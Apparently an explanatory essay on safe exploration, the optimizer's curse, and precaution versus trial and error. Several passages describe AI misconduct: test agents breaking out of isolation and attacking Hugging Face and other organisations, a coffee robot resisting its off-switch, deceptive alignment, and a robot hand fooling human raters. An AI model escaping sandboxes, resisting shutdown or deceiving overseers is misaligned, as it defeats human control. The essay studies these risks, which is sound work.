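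Cohen and colleagues designed a learner called Mentee for a much wider range of worlds. It lets a mentor act in its place when it predicts that watching will teach it a lot. In the long run, it does at least as well as the mentor, and the mentor acts less and less often. They tested it on a 10 × 10 grid in which each square had a 20% chance of being a trap with a permanent penalty. The mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Mentee used the mentor on about 7% of its steps and, on average over 20 simulations, got more reward than the mentor. It also got more reward than three asymptotically optimal learners, which explored until they fell into traps.

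They prefer a mentor who acts to one who only vetoes bad proposals, because an experienced pilot may never attempt a certain complicated series of manoeuvres, yet may not recognise the danger when a computer suggests it. But only Mentee's exploration is safe. When it acts on its own, it may still draw the wrong conclusion from what it has seen and destroy itself.

### Assuming the worst

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) proposes a pessimistic agent meant to avoid this kind of mistake. The agent selects models of the world, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β. It scores each strategy by the lowest reward that any of these models predicts, and chooses the strategy with the highest score. It asks a mentor to act instead if every strategy might lead to zero reward, or if the mentor seems likely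 to do much better.

Suppose nobody near a kitchen robot has ever poured water on burning oil. One of the robot's models matches the real world. Another is identical except that all reward stops forever once someone pours water on burning oil. Until that happens, both models fit everything the robot sees, so their relative probabilities never change. If β is high enough, the second model stays in the group. The worst-case reward for pouring the water is then zero, so the robot does something else or asks its mentor.

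The robot doesn't need a list of disasters for this to work. For any event that has not happened before, and that the agent's models are powerful enough to detect, Cohen and Hutter prove that

probability that the agent is the first to cause it ≤ (1 − β) / *w*

where *w* is the initial probability of the model in which all reward stops after that event. If *w* is one in a million, an agent with β = 0.99 has no useful guarantee, because the right-hand side is 10,000. To bring the limit down to 1%, β has to be 0.99999999. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a long time first, so that the true model becomes much more probable. This raises the probability of the model in which reward stops too, but it can't change the ratio between the two. If that model starts out a million times less probable than the true one, no amount of watching the mentor will bring it above one in a million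 before the event happens.

The agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor, and its chance of asking for help goes to zero. It can do better if, for example, the mentor chooses between two familiar actions by tossing a coin, because the agent will learn to favour the one that earns more reward. But the theorem applies to good events as well as bad ones, so an agent cautious enough never to cause the first explosion of some kind may also never be the first to try a new cure.

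Cohen and Hutter assume that the agent's models include both the true world and the mentor's way of acting. The calculations are also generally far too large to carry out. The guarantee doesn't cover the mentor's own actions, so anyone in the kitchen still depends on the mentor not to pour the water.

### How often does the learner have to ask?

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, studied how much help a learner needs from a mentor if a single mistake can be fatal. They measured success by multiplying the chances of avoiding catastrophe in each round. A risk of 1 in 1,000 per round leaves about a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 rounds, but only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving 10,000 rounds. Most theories of learning require only that the average loss per round goes to zero, which allows any number of disasters if they are rare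 enough. Plaut and colleagues wanted the learner's total chance of catastrophe to approach the mentor's.

Their first result is that if the share of rounds in which a learner asks for help goes to zero, in the worst case it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if its mentor never would. Suppose each situation is a random number between 0 and 1, and this range is divided into 10,000 equal sections. The learner has two possible actions. In each section one of them is safe, and knowing which one gives no information about the other sections. A learner that asks 1,000 questions in a million rounds leaves at least 9,000 sections unexplored. It has to guess in those sections, so it makes about 450,000 mistakes. If each mistake carries an average 1 in 40,000 risk of catastrophe, the learner's chance of avoiding a catastrophe is about 1 in 80,000.

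Their positive result avoids this problem with two assumptions. First, the mentor's strategy belongs to a known set that is simple enough to learn from examples. This excludes mentors whose answers can change independently in any number of sections. Second, an action that the mentor takes in one situation is almost as safe in a similar one. The learner mostly follows strategies that have agreed with the mentor so far, which keeps mistakes rare. Before taking an action, it also asks for help if it has not seen the mentor take that action in a similar enough situation, which keeps each mistake small.

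As the number of rounds *T* grows, both the extra risk of catastrophe and the share of rounds with a question go to zero. But this can take a very long time. If *n* numbers describe each situation, and one ignores constants and logarithms, the limits fall as

extra risk: *T*^(−1/(2*n* + 1))

share of rounds with a question: *T*^(−1/(4*n* + 2))

With *n* = 1, making *T* a million times larger divides the first limit by 100 and the second by 10. With *n* = 10, it roughly halves the first and reduces the second by only about 28%. These are limits on the worst case, so a learner may do much better in practice, but the proof guarantees little when situations are complicated.

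The guarantee compares the learner only with its mentor. If a careless doctor supervises an AI system that treats patients, the system can become careless too and harm them. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if no mentor is almost always safe, it may be better not to build the system.

In 2024, Plaut and colleagues left open whether a similar method could work when the learner's actions also affect which situations it meets later. Plaut and other colleagues described such a method in 2025. The learner's average loss and the share of situations in which it asks for help both approach zero over time, even when some actions are irreversible. This result again assumes that the learner can ask for help and apply the answers to similar situations.

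In all these results, the mentor supplies the knowledge that the learner would otherwise have to get by falling into traps.

### Backtracking on a website

Backtracking is easy on paper or in a computer's memory, but in the real world it works only if the searcher can undo its actions.

*Tree Search for Language Model Agents* (Koh, McAleer and colleagues, 2024) tested search with backtracking in programs that use language models to carry out tasks on websites. The language model suggests several actions, such as clicking a link or typing in a search box. The program carries them out, and a language model judges from screenshots how promising each resulting page is. The program then continues from the most promising page so far, which may mean going back several steps. On 910 tasks, this search raised the success rate of a program based on GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, from 18.9% to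 26.4%.

The browser's "back" button wasn't reliable enough for backtracking, because it can lose text the agent has typed or its place on the page. Instead, the program reset the whole website and repeated the actions that led to the page it was returning to. This was possible because the websites were copies the researchers ran themselves. An agent can't reset a real shop's website, and repeating the actions there might place the same order twice.

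Koh and colleagues acknowledge that an agent on real websites would have to avoid "destructive" actions, which are difficult to undo. Searching makes such actions more likely because the agent tries more things. If 1% of the actions it considers would place an unwanted order, an agent that carries out 20 of them has an 18% chance of placing at least one.

They suggest training a program to recognise destructive actions, or writing rules that forbid certain pages. Either could let a harmful action through or block one that the task requires. For example, an agent asked to buy a pair of shoes eventually has to place an order. It can compare shoes and fill and empty the basket as often as needed, as long as it places the order only after it has finished searching.

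Whether an action is reversible also depends on what has to be restored. A refund for a pair of shoes returns the buyer's money, but it doesn't undo the seller's work of packing and posting them. Someone can delete an email from their own account, but a person who has read it may still remember it.

People often prepare for trial and error by making more mistakes reversible. Programmers, for example, save a copy of their code before they change it. Cohen and colleagues compare this to how parents let children explore fairly freely in a place where they might break an arm but not their neck. The children still make mistakes and get hurt, but they can recover and use what they learned when they later encounter more dangerous places.

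## Is it safe to try bad options only in thought?

The philosopher Karl Popper said that people who can criticise their own ideas let their hypotheses die in their stead. Someone who wonders whether to walk across a frozen lake can imagine the ice breaking and stay on the shore.

Daniel Dennett built on this in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995). A "Darwinian" creature has fixed behaviour from birth and dies if that behaviour is wrong. A "Skinnerian" creature tries different actions and repeats those that work, so it can learn from a mistake if it survives. A "Popperian" creature first tries actions in an inner model of its surroundings, and carries out only those that work well in the model.

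Dennett pointed out that the inner model must contain a lot of accurate information about the outside world. Someone who thinks that ice is always thick could imagine walking safely across a frozen lake, then try it and drown. Trying options in thought is safe only if running the model also does no harm and nothing inside it affects the world before the creature chooses.

### The best-looking option is usually overrated

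Even if estimates are right on average, the highest of them will usually be too high. Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006).

Suppose a baker is comparing ten recipes, each of which would sell 100 loaves a day. The baker's sales estimates are right on average, but their errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 loaves, so about two-thirds of the estimates are within 10 loaves of the truth. If the baker picks the recipe with the highest estimate, that estimate will average about 115 loaves, because it is the one with the largest overestimate, but the recipe will still sell 100.

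The gap grows with the number of recipes. Smith and Winkler calculated it for up to ten options, and a formula from Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, gives the larger values:

| Recipes compared | 1 | 3 | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average overestimate for the winner, in standard deviations | 0 | 0.85 | 1.54 | 3.24 | 4.87 |
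| The same, in loaves a day | 0 | 8.5 | 15.4 | 32.4 | 48.7 |

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that the winner's error, meaning its estimate minus its true value, can't be negative on average, even if the errors don't follow a bell curve. The recipe the baker chooses has at least as high an estimate as the recipe that would really sell best, and its true sales are no higher. Its error is therefore at least as large as the best recipe's. If the estimates are right on average, the best recipe's error averages zero, so the chosen recipe's error averages zero or more.

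Errors that affect every option equally don't add to the problem. If the baker has overestimated the number of people in the town, all the estimates will be too high, but choosing the highest won't make this error larger.

An overrated option can still be a good one. The baker loses nothing by choosing among equally good recipes, unless the high estimate leads to some other mistake, such as renting a bigger shop. If the recipes differ, the estimates still help. When three recipes would sell 90, 100 and 110 loaves, the baker picks the best one 73% of the time and overestimates the chosen recipe's sales by 5.4 loaves on average, according to Smith and Winkler's correction (2007) to their own figures. That is more than twice the 2.2 loaves implied by their original paper. With thousands of options, the one with the highest estimate will rarely be the very best, but *Calculating The Gaussian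 Expected Maximum* notes that it is still usually well above average.

Smith and Winkler correct for this by combining each estimate with what one expected beforehand. Suppose the baker knows that recipes usually sell about 100 loaves, and that their true sales vary by as much as the errors do. The baker should then halve each estimate's distance from 100. The highest of 1,000 estimates will average about 146, so the baker should expect that recipe to sell about 123 loaves. The recipe with the highest of ten estimates would sell only about 111 on average, so it is still worth considering more recipes.

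In this example, the correction doesn't change the choice. But it can when some estimates are less reliable than others. An estimate of 150 loaves with a standard error of 20 should come down to 110, while an estimate of 140 with a standard error of 10 should come down to 120, which makes the second option the better choice. Ben-Haim objects that someone has to supply these probabilities, and they may be wrong too.

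### Plans that fool the evaluator

The overestimate grows slowly in the baker's case because large errors are extremely rare when errors follow a bell curve. Other evaluators occasionally make enormous mistakes. Suppose a typing error in the baker's spreadsheet gives one recipe in a million an estimate of 10,000 loaves, although nobody would buy the bread. A baker who compares ten recipes has a 1 in 100,000 chance of encountering one with this error, but a program that compares ten million will almost certainly encounter at least one and choose it.

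Turner and Baker (2022), in *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs*, argue that it is a mistake to build an AI system that chooses the highest-scoring of all possible plans, as AIXI does. Suppose a panel of people scores each plan by how many diamonds they think it will produce. Among the vast number of possible plans, some would contain something that confuses the panel into reporting a huge number. A system that searched every plan would find these and choose one of them over any honest way of making diamonds.

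They illustrate this with two children whose mother wants them to work hard at school. One child wants to work hard, and the other wants to do whatever his mother would rate as working hard. At first the children behave alike. But the mother has a crush on the gym teacher and overrates any plan that involves spending time near him. The second child gradually learns to exploit this and other faults in her judgement, while the first has no reason to look for them.

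The first child could still make mistakes, because he too needs some way of telling which plans involve hard work. Turner accepts this, but claims that the child isn't searching for plans that exploit such mistakes, and considers only a few plans anyway. Turner and Baker give the example of a person choosing between three research projects who underrates one because of a bad mood. This person may miss the best project, but the mistake is unlikely to be disastrous.

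A reader of the post added that an agent can evaluate its search method as well as its plans. If it understands that listing every plan and choosing the one with the highest score would select a plan it overrates, it has a good reason to search differently. The baker, for example, could consider only variations on recipes that already sell, and check any estimate above 200 loaves by hand.

Another reader objected that this agent still picks the highest-scoring of the plans it considers, so it may still fool itself. People consider few plans, but they still fall for scams and join destructive cults, sometimes after thinking hard about difficult questions. Turner agreed that some risk remains, but thought it would be much smaller for an agent that tries to avoid misleading plans than for one that searches for high scores wherever they come from. Critics also pointed out that if searching widely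 produces better plans, some people will build systems that do it, so somebody still has to learn how to make them safe.

The argument against searching all plans seems right if some plans can badly fool the evaluator, but it is much less clear how far an agent has to narrow its search. An agent also needs to know some of its own weaknesses to decide which plans to leave out, and it may have learned about them by being fooled before.

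### Choosing at random from the good plans

In 2016 the AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed a compromise called a *quantiliser*. It starts with a source of fairly safe plans, such as those people would normally suggest. It then picks at random from, say, the top-scoring 1% instead of taking the plan with the highest score.

A 1% quantiliser can make any given plan at most 100 times more likely than it was in the original source. If the source would produce a disastrous plan one time in a million, the quantiliser will therefore choose a disastrous plan at most one time in 10,000, even if every such plan fools the evaluator into giving it a top score. In general, if *q* is the fraction of plans it picks from, then

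expected harm from the quantiliser ≤ expected harm from the original source / *q*

A smaller *q* gives better plans if the evaluator is good, but it weakens the guarantee. The risk also adds up, so someone who uses the 1% quantiliser for 1,000 separate decisions could face nearly a 10% chance of at least one disaster.

Turner and Baker ask where the plans would come from and how anyone would choose *q*. If every possible plan were equally likely, the top 1% might consist mostly of plans that fool the evaluator. The quantiliser is safe only if its source of plans is safe, and people's usual plans are fairly safe partly because earlier people tried worse ones. The quantiliser may also fail to find a plan that is much better than anything people would suggest.

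### What the evaluator leaves out

An evaluator can measure one thing perfectly and still lead to bad choices because it ignores something else. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* studies what happens when an optimiser maximises a *proxy*, a simpler measure that stands in for what people value.

In his example, people care equally about two things, such as happiness and beauty. Call the amounts *x* and *y*, so the total value is *x* + *y*. Neither amount can be negative, and limited resources mean that

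2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20

The best result is about 3.32 units each of happiness and beauty, for a total of 6.64. But beauty is hard to measure, so the optimiser maximises happiness alone and ends with about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. That is a loss if people started with 3 units of each, but a small gain if they started with 2 of each, so optimising even a poor proxy can be better than doing nothing.

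Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proved that if everything competes for the same limited resources, fully maximising the proxy drives whatever it ignores down to the lowest possible level. Neth adds that this leaves people worse off than they started if, for at least one thing the proxy ignores, every possible state with that thing at its lowest level is worse than the present one. This condition seems plausible for many things people value. A university department that counts only publications may at first produce more good research, but if it stops caring whether the papers contain anything new, it will probably end up worse than before.

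Neth also discusses the remedy of stopping as soon as things get worse. In the example, suppose happiness and beauty both start at 2, and the optimiser raises happiness without reducing beauty until resources run out. The total rises from 4 to 6. After that, each gain in happiness is smaller than the loss of beauty it causes, so people should stop. Neth warns that it can be hard to tell whether things are getting worse, because the effects may be delayed or have other causes.

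This remedy doesn't work well for a search that takes place entirely in thought. Gradual trial and error gives people a chance to notice what the measure leaves out, but an optimiser that compares all the final states will immediately choose the one without any beauty, and nobody will see the losses along the way. People could ask to see the optimiser's plan before it acts, but they would then have to notice from a description that beauty is missing.

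### Searches that look for harm

A different problem arises when the system is searching for something harmful. Suppose the owners of an AI system don't want it to use the internet, so they unplug the cable. If the system then searches for another way to connect, the owners are relying on that search to fail.

*Non-adversarial principle*, an article on the AI safety website Arbital, argues that designers should never run a computation that searches for ways to hurt them, even if they expect it to find none. They can block only the ways out that they think of, and a sufficiently clever system may think of one they missed. Even if the search fails, it wastes computing power.

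Considering a bad option and rejecting it is different from favoring it but being unable to carry it out. A program that plans an ambulance's route may evaluate driving through a crowd, predict that people would be hurt, and give the route a very low score, as its designers want. Another program may give the route a high score but fail to find a way past the barrier around the crowd. Neither ambulance hits anyone, but the second is safe only because of the barrier.

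Yudkowsky (2016), in *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, suggests telling the two cases apart by asking what the system would do if it suddenly knew everything and could bring about any outcome it chose. The first ambulance program would still avoid the crowd, while the second would drive through it. Yudkowsky compares failing this test to a fault that would blow up a rocket's engines whenever four planets lined up. Engineers would fix the fault even if no alignment were due for a hundred years, because it would show that they had made a more general mistake.

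A system can pass Yudkowsky's test by noticing that its abilities have suddenly grown and pausing until people have checked it. It doesn't have to use unlimited power well, which might seem too strict a requirement because no real system will ever be all-powerful.

Arbital's *Directing, vs. limiting, vs. opposing* describes two ways to follow the principle. Designers can *direct* the system to pursue good results, so that they don't mind if its searches succeed. Or they can *limit* it, so that it doesn't reason about subjects where they aren't yet sure of its aims. *Opposing* the system, by blocking what it tries to do, should only be a fallback. Arbital compares this to the concrete shell around a nuclear reactor. Engineers build the shell in case the core melts, but they don't design the reactor on the assumption that it will.

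The main difficulty is that useful searches can contain unwanted ones. A robot that looks for reliable ways to fetch coffee may notice that it can't fetch any if someone switches it off. It may then look for ways to prevent that, although nobody asked it to. Arbital describes several attempts to solve this problem, each of which creates another:

- If the designers make the robot want to have an off-switch, it may want the switch to exist but never be pressed.
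- If they make it want people to be able to press the switch whenever they like, it may try to stop them from wanting to.
- If they make it want to shut down after someone presses the switch, it may first build another machine to fetch the coffee.
- If they try to keep it from thinking about the switch at all, it may rediscover the switch, because any accurate description of the room includes it.

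Arbital calls putting the principle into practice a major open problem. Designers would need to control which smaller searches a larger one starts, and they don't know how to do this in general.

Some searches for harm are also useful, because finding a possible harm helps someone prevent it. A bank may pay someone to look for weaknesses in its computers, and a chess program has to look for its opponent's strongest replies. The danger of such a search depends mostly on who gets the results, since a list of the bank's weaknesses would help anyone who stole it as well as the people repairing them.

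### Simulated people

To judge some options, an optimiser has to predict how people will react. It could do this by simulating them. In "Nonperson Predicates" (2008), Yudkowsky worried that a sufficiently detailed simulation of a person might itself be a person. If so, a program that tested a hundred ways of telling someone about a death in the family might cause a hundred simulated people to grieve, and then delete them, before the real person was told.

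The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this kind of harm *mind crime* in *Superintelligence* (2014). He imagined an AI system that creates trillions of conscious simulations to learn about human psychology and then destroys them. The harm happens during the search, so rejecting the bad options afterwards doesn't prevent it.

As a safeguard, Yudkowsky proposes testing each simulation before the optimiser may run it. The test must reject every simulation that is a person, but it may also reject some that aren't. For example, it could allow a simple calculation of how many people will catch a bus and reject anything that resembles a whole human brain. Designers wouldn't need a complete theory of consciousness to build such a test. But it would have to allow enough simulations to be useful, and it might reject the most accurate way to predict a person.

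It is also uncertain whether a simulation could be conscious at all. Some philosophers think consciousness depends on biology, in which case a simulation of grief would hurt nobody, just as a simulation of rain makes nothing wet. An optimiser can often avoid the question by simulating people in less detail. For example, a doctor can predict that a patient will be upset by bad news without reproducing the patient's brain. However, some predictions will be less accurate with less detail.

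### Optimisers inside a search

Some options are programs, and the usual way to find out what a program does is to run it. If the program has its own goals, considering it this way means letting it act, at least inside the test.

In *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues studied how a search for a good program, such as training a neural network, could produce a program that is itself an optimiser. They called this a *mesa-optimiser*. They compared the search to evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants but produced people who often have other aims and use contraception.

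A mesa-optimiser's aim may match its designers' aim in every test but differ elsewhere. For example, if every maze in the tests has a green exit, a program may learn to look for green things instead of exits. Hubinger and colleagues were more worried about a program that understands that it is in training. Such a program might do what its designers want only so that they don't change it, then pursue a different aim once they start using it. They called this *deceptive alignment*. The program's good behaviour in tests would be little evidence of how it would behave afterwards.

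The chess and Sokoban experiments show that training can produce networks that plan, but planning a few moves in a game is very different from having a hidden aim. The experiments don't measure how likely ordinary training is to produce deceptive alignment.

In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano asked whether choosing the smallest *circuit* that does a task would avoid the problem, or whether that circuit could still contain an optimiser with an aim of its own. A circuit is a fixed network of simple logical operations. One reason to think the smallest one couldn't contain such an optimiser is that a deceptive circuit has to compute that doing the task well serves its hidden aim. A circuit that just did the task could leave out that step and be smaller.

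In 2019 Hubinger argued that choosing the smallest circuit for a task doesn't always avoid deception. For some tasks, the smallest circuit may be one that searches for a program and runs it. That program may be deceptive, because the search doesn't have to prefer the most efficient program. His argument depends on certain assumptions and on tasks constructed for the purpose, so it doesn't show that the smallest circuits are usually deceptive. In practice, nobody can find the smallest circuit for a complicated task.

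Designers can also reduce this danger by choosing what kind of options to search. A delivery company that compares lists of addresses doesn't have to worry that one of the lists has a hidden aim.

### Ideas that change the thinker

Trying an idea in thought also assumes that the thinker can put it aside afterwards. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, an AI alignment researcher, argues that gaining new understanding can change how a mind works. People want advanced AI systems partly because such systems might understand things that no person does. Benson-Tilsen calls the process of reaching that understanding a "voyage of novelty".

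Some new knowledge fits into a mind without changing much else, as when someone learns a word or how to open a car door. Other discoveries change how the mind thinks about many subjects. A mathematician who learns to look for extreme cases may start to do the same with problems in law or engineering. Benson-Tilsen worries that nobody understands how changes of this second kind affect what a mind does, or how to keep control of the mind while they happen.

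He thinks people can safely supervise some kinds of novelty without fully understanding them. No one knows exactly why a chess program makes each move, but it can only play chess. A new fact about an obscure species of grass is unlikely to give a mind much power over the world. But ideas that are each safe can be dangerous together, as when someone combines several harmless facts to work out how to make a weapon.

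In a search, the evaluator may change along with the ideas it judges. A student might read a philosophy book only to find its mistakes, and finish with a different view of what counts as a mistake. The new view may be better, but the student would have rejected it before reading the book, and it can't serve as an independent check on itself.

Not every thought has this effect. A program that compares van routes works the same way after rejecting a thousand of them. People can also save a copy of an AI system before it learns something new, and restore the copy if the new version behaves badly. Humans can't backtrack this way, but restoring the copy also removes the understanding that people wanted the system to gain, and it doesn't undo anything the new version has already done. Benson-Tilsen presents his argument as research notes and says that the idea of safely supervised novelty still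 lacks a clear definition. His argument gives a reason for caution but doesn't estimate how often new understanding makes a mind dangerous.

### When a test reaches the real world

Isolating a test protects the outside world only if the isolation works. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (*OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI, August 2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported the following month that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack, and that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test scored them. Anthropic also disclosed in July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests (*Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, Anadolu Agency, July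 2026).

The agents in these cases could run programs and take other actions, and the developers relied on the surroundings to keep those actions harmless, so the cases don't show that thinking about an attack is as dangerous as carrying one out. A program that could only print a list of plans for people to read could not have done the same damage. But people would then have to judge the plans from their descriptions, so they could again be fooled, and they would learn less about what the program does when it can act.

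Testing behind a barrier is still much safer than testing without one. But a barrier gives less protection when the system behind it is good at finding weaknesses, and those systems are often the ones people most want to test. Arbital recommends isolating an AI system during development but designing it as if the isolation might fail. Developers can look for holes by running harmless programs behind the barrier first, but a program that never tries to get out may miss holes that a more capable one would find.

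## Can a society master a dangerous technology without trial and error?

Isolated tests limit the damage mistakes can do. But somebody eventually has to use a new technology outside the laboratory, and people disagree about how much to learn first. The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky thought waiting for proof of safety would leave people in more danger. Nick Bostrom argued that a society can't learn from its mistakes if the first serious one ends it.

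### Boilers and joggers

In March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and about half the reactor's core melted. Four days later, in a letter called *Trial Without Error* (1979), Wildavsky denied that the accident had refuted his view that avoiding all risk is the riskiest policy. He wrote that critics of nuclear power wanted to replace trial and error with a rule of "no trials without guarantees against error". This rule would forbid everything new, because nobody can know in advance how a new activity will turn out.

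He thought the steam engine would have failed such a test. Early boilers often exploded, and engineers learned from the explosions what to forbid. After one killed 58 people at a shoe factory in Massachusetts in 1905, the state passed a boiler law, and in 1915 American engineers published a national code.

Wildavsky developed the argument in his book *Searching for Safety* (1988). In it he criticized the economist David Pearce, who wanted to keep a technology out of use until people had solved the problems it would create. Wildavsky replied that people discover many of those problems, and their solutions, only by using the technology. Forbidding an unsafe step therefore prevents the learning that would make later steps safe.

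The book begins with the example of jogging, which strains the heart during a run but strengthens it over time. In a 1984 study of men in the Seattle area, David Siscovick and colleagues found that the most active men were about five times as likely to have a cardiac arrest during vigorous exercise as at other times. Yet their overall risk was 60% lower than that of inactive men. Exercise may not explain the whole difference, since healthier men may exercise more. But a rule against anything that briefly raises risk could easily shorten people's lives.

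Bans can also replace a known danger with an unknown one. According to Contemporary Thinkers, a website about political thinkers, Wildavsky warned that banning slightly toxic chemicals with a long record of use might lead people to use others they knew much less about. Something like this happened when the European Union restricted bisphenol A in till receipts in 2020. Many paper makers switched to bisphenol S, a less studied relative that has similar effects on hormones in laboratory tests.

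CEI, a think tank that campaigns against regulation, summarises a weaker part of his case as "wealthier is healthier" in *Risks in the Modern World*. The argument is that money spent preventing small risks can't be spent on food, doctors and better houses. Richer people tend to live longer, but richer countries also tend to regulate more, so the pattern doesn't show that less regulation would make anyone healthier.

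### How much to prevent in advance

Wildavsky didn't want people to rely on trial and error alone. He distinguished *anticipation*, preventing a danger before it occurs, from *resilience*, the capacity to recover from dangers nobody foresaw. In the 1979 letter he wrote that a society needs both, and that it should guard in advance against the most likely or most dangerous harms. He also said he would want to limit nuclear power if it were about to dominate the energy industry, because a country with several sources of energy can cope if one fails.

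In Wildavsky's book, the right balance between preventing harm and keeping resources to respond to it depends on how well people can predict a danger and how much they know about preventing it. If a river floods every spring and engineers know how to build levees, the town should build them. If nobody knows what will go wrong or what would help, the town should keep money and equipment it can use for many purposes. Routledge, the book's current publisher, writes in its summary that Wildavsky agreed society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm.

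Supporters of precaution can accept most of this and still object that trial and error often fails to correct mistakes. Asbestos is a standard example. A British factory inspector, Lucy Deane, described the harm done by asbestos dust in 1898, but Britain didn't ban the last common type until 1999. The diseases take decades to appear, and they mostly affected workers, while manufacturers and customers got the benefits.

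The precautionary principle is also usually more modest than the rule Wildavsky attacked. Under the version governments adopted at Rio de Janeiro in 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. This lets people try new things without first proving them safe. Wildavsky's objection is strong against a demand for proof of safety, but much weaker against a demand for care in proportion to the possible harm.

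Some errors affect everybody at once. Manufacturers chose chlorofluorocarbons for refrigerators in the 1930s because they were much safer in a kitchen than the poisonous gases they replaced. Forty years later, chemists realised that the chlorine in them could destroy the ozone layer. Governments agreed to limit them in 1987, and the ozone layer is now recovering, so people learned from this error in time. But Paul Crutzen, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on ozone, said in 1995 that people had been lucky. If industry had used similar compounds of bromine, which destroys ozone much faster, ozone loss might have been catastrophic worldwide by the 1970s, before anyone understood the cause.

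### When the first error is final

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom discussed existential disasters, which would wipe out intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically limit what it could achieve. He pointed out that people learned to deal with earthquakes, epidemics, poisonous foods and industrial accidents because these had happened many times. People can't learn to deal with existential disasters this way, so he concluded that they have to foresee and prevent them, even if that requires considerable sacrifice.

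His earliest man-made example was the first atomic bomb test, in 1945. Some physicists had worried that the explosion might set the atmosphere on fire, and they couldn't find out by trying it. They calculated that it wouldn't, and they were right. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord compares this with a calculation that was wrong. In 1954, American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll to release about as much energy as 6 million tons of TNT. It released 15 million tons' worth, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing. A society that gives up trial and error for its largest dangers has to rely on theories that may contain such mistakes.

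An essay published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) objects that Bostrom treats risk only as a threat and neglects the opportunities that come with it. Lost opportunities matter, but most of them are reversible, unlike a society's self-destruction. A society that postpones a useful invention for ten years can still have it later.

Wildavsky's method of trial and error works only if some people survive to learn from the errors. *When Safety Becomes Dangerous*, Reason's review of his book, describes a free society as one in which very large numbers of people take small risks. Some are harmed and the rest learn from what happened to them, which is how a species can survive the deaths of many of its members. Bostrom was writing about disasters that leave nobody to learn. The theorems on traps support him, since no learner can be sure of avoiding a trap it knows nothing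 about.

The two positions are compatible for most technologies, because Wildavsky accepted some prevention of large harms and Bostrom's argument doesn't rule out small experiments. They lead to different advice only where a technology might cause both small accidents and one that society couldn't recover from. It then matters a great deal whether people can learn from the small accidents how to prevent the unrecoverable one.

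### What small errors can teach

The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania began much like an earlier one at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio. In September 1977, a valve at Davis-Besse stuck open, and the operators misread their instruments and reduced the emergency cooling. The reactor was not seriously damaged, because it was running at only 9% of full power and somebody noticed the open valve after about 20 minutes. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors urged the company to warn other operators. The warning hadn't reached Three Mile Island 18 months later, when the same kind of valve stuck open there and the operators made the same mistakes with the reactor at nearly full power.

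Here a small error revealed almost everything people needed to know to prevent a larger one, which supports Wildavsky. It also shows that someone has to pass the lesson on. The error was a useful warning only because the two reactors were so alike.

A long run without accidents is only limited evidence of safety. If every trial carries the same risk *p*, the chance of *n* trials without a disaster is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. After 1,000 trials without a disaster, one can be fairly confident that the risk is below 0.3% per trial, but not that it is below one in a million. That would take about three million trials without a disaster. Wildavsky argued against demanding proof that no harm will occur, because such proof is so difficult. If nobody could survive the disaster, this difficulty is also a reason not to be reassured by a good record.

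Engineers who understand why things fail can break a few beams and calculate what a bridge will bear, instead of breaking three million bridges. The calculation is reliable as long as the beams and the bridge fail for the same reasons.

### The "first critical try"

People disagree in the same way about advanced AI. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky wrote that people have to get the aims of an AI system right on the "first critical try", meaning the first time anybody runs a system so capable that it would kill everyone if its aims were wrong. He didn't think the problem was impossible in principle, and said a textbook from a hundred years in the future might contain simple methods that work. But he thought researchers normally find such methods by failing repeatedly, which they couldn't do here because the first failure would kill them.

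Yudkowsky and Nate Soares restated the argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) as a gap between "before" and "after". Before, an AI system is too weak to defeat humanity or stop people from changing it; after, it could do both if it tried. Researchers can experiment freely before, but their methods have to work after, under conditions they could never test. The book compares this to launching space probes, which nobody can reach if something breaks; running nuclear reactors, where events can move faster than the operators; and defending computers against attackers who look for unusual weaknesses.

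The argument works only if the two periods differ in a relevant way. Deceptive alignment would make them differ, because a system with hidden aims has no reason to rebel while it is too weak to succeed.

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), johnswentworth described other ways in which building, testing and fixing can fail. A system's abilities might grow too suddenly for anyone to fix problems in time, the system might hide its faults, or people might never look for them. In one of his examples, someone asks an AI system for a cheap and simple fusion generator and gets a design that works perfectly. The person never thinks to ask whether the design would also make it easy to build a bomb, so no test reveals the danger.

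Training itself can hide faults if it rewards whatever people approve of. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball by having people choose between videos of its attempts. The hand learned to hover between the ball and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping the ball. The researchers noticed and added visual cues that made depth easier to judge. johnswentworth worries that more capable systems will fail in ways people don't notice, and that training will then make those failures more common.

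He also argued that researchers should concentrate on such cases, because people will probably solve the other problems anyway. This is a reason to prepare for cases in which testing fails, but it doesn't show how likely they are.

### Practising on weaker systems

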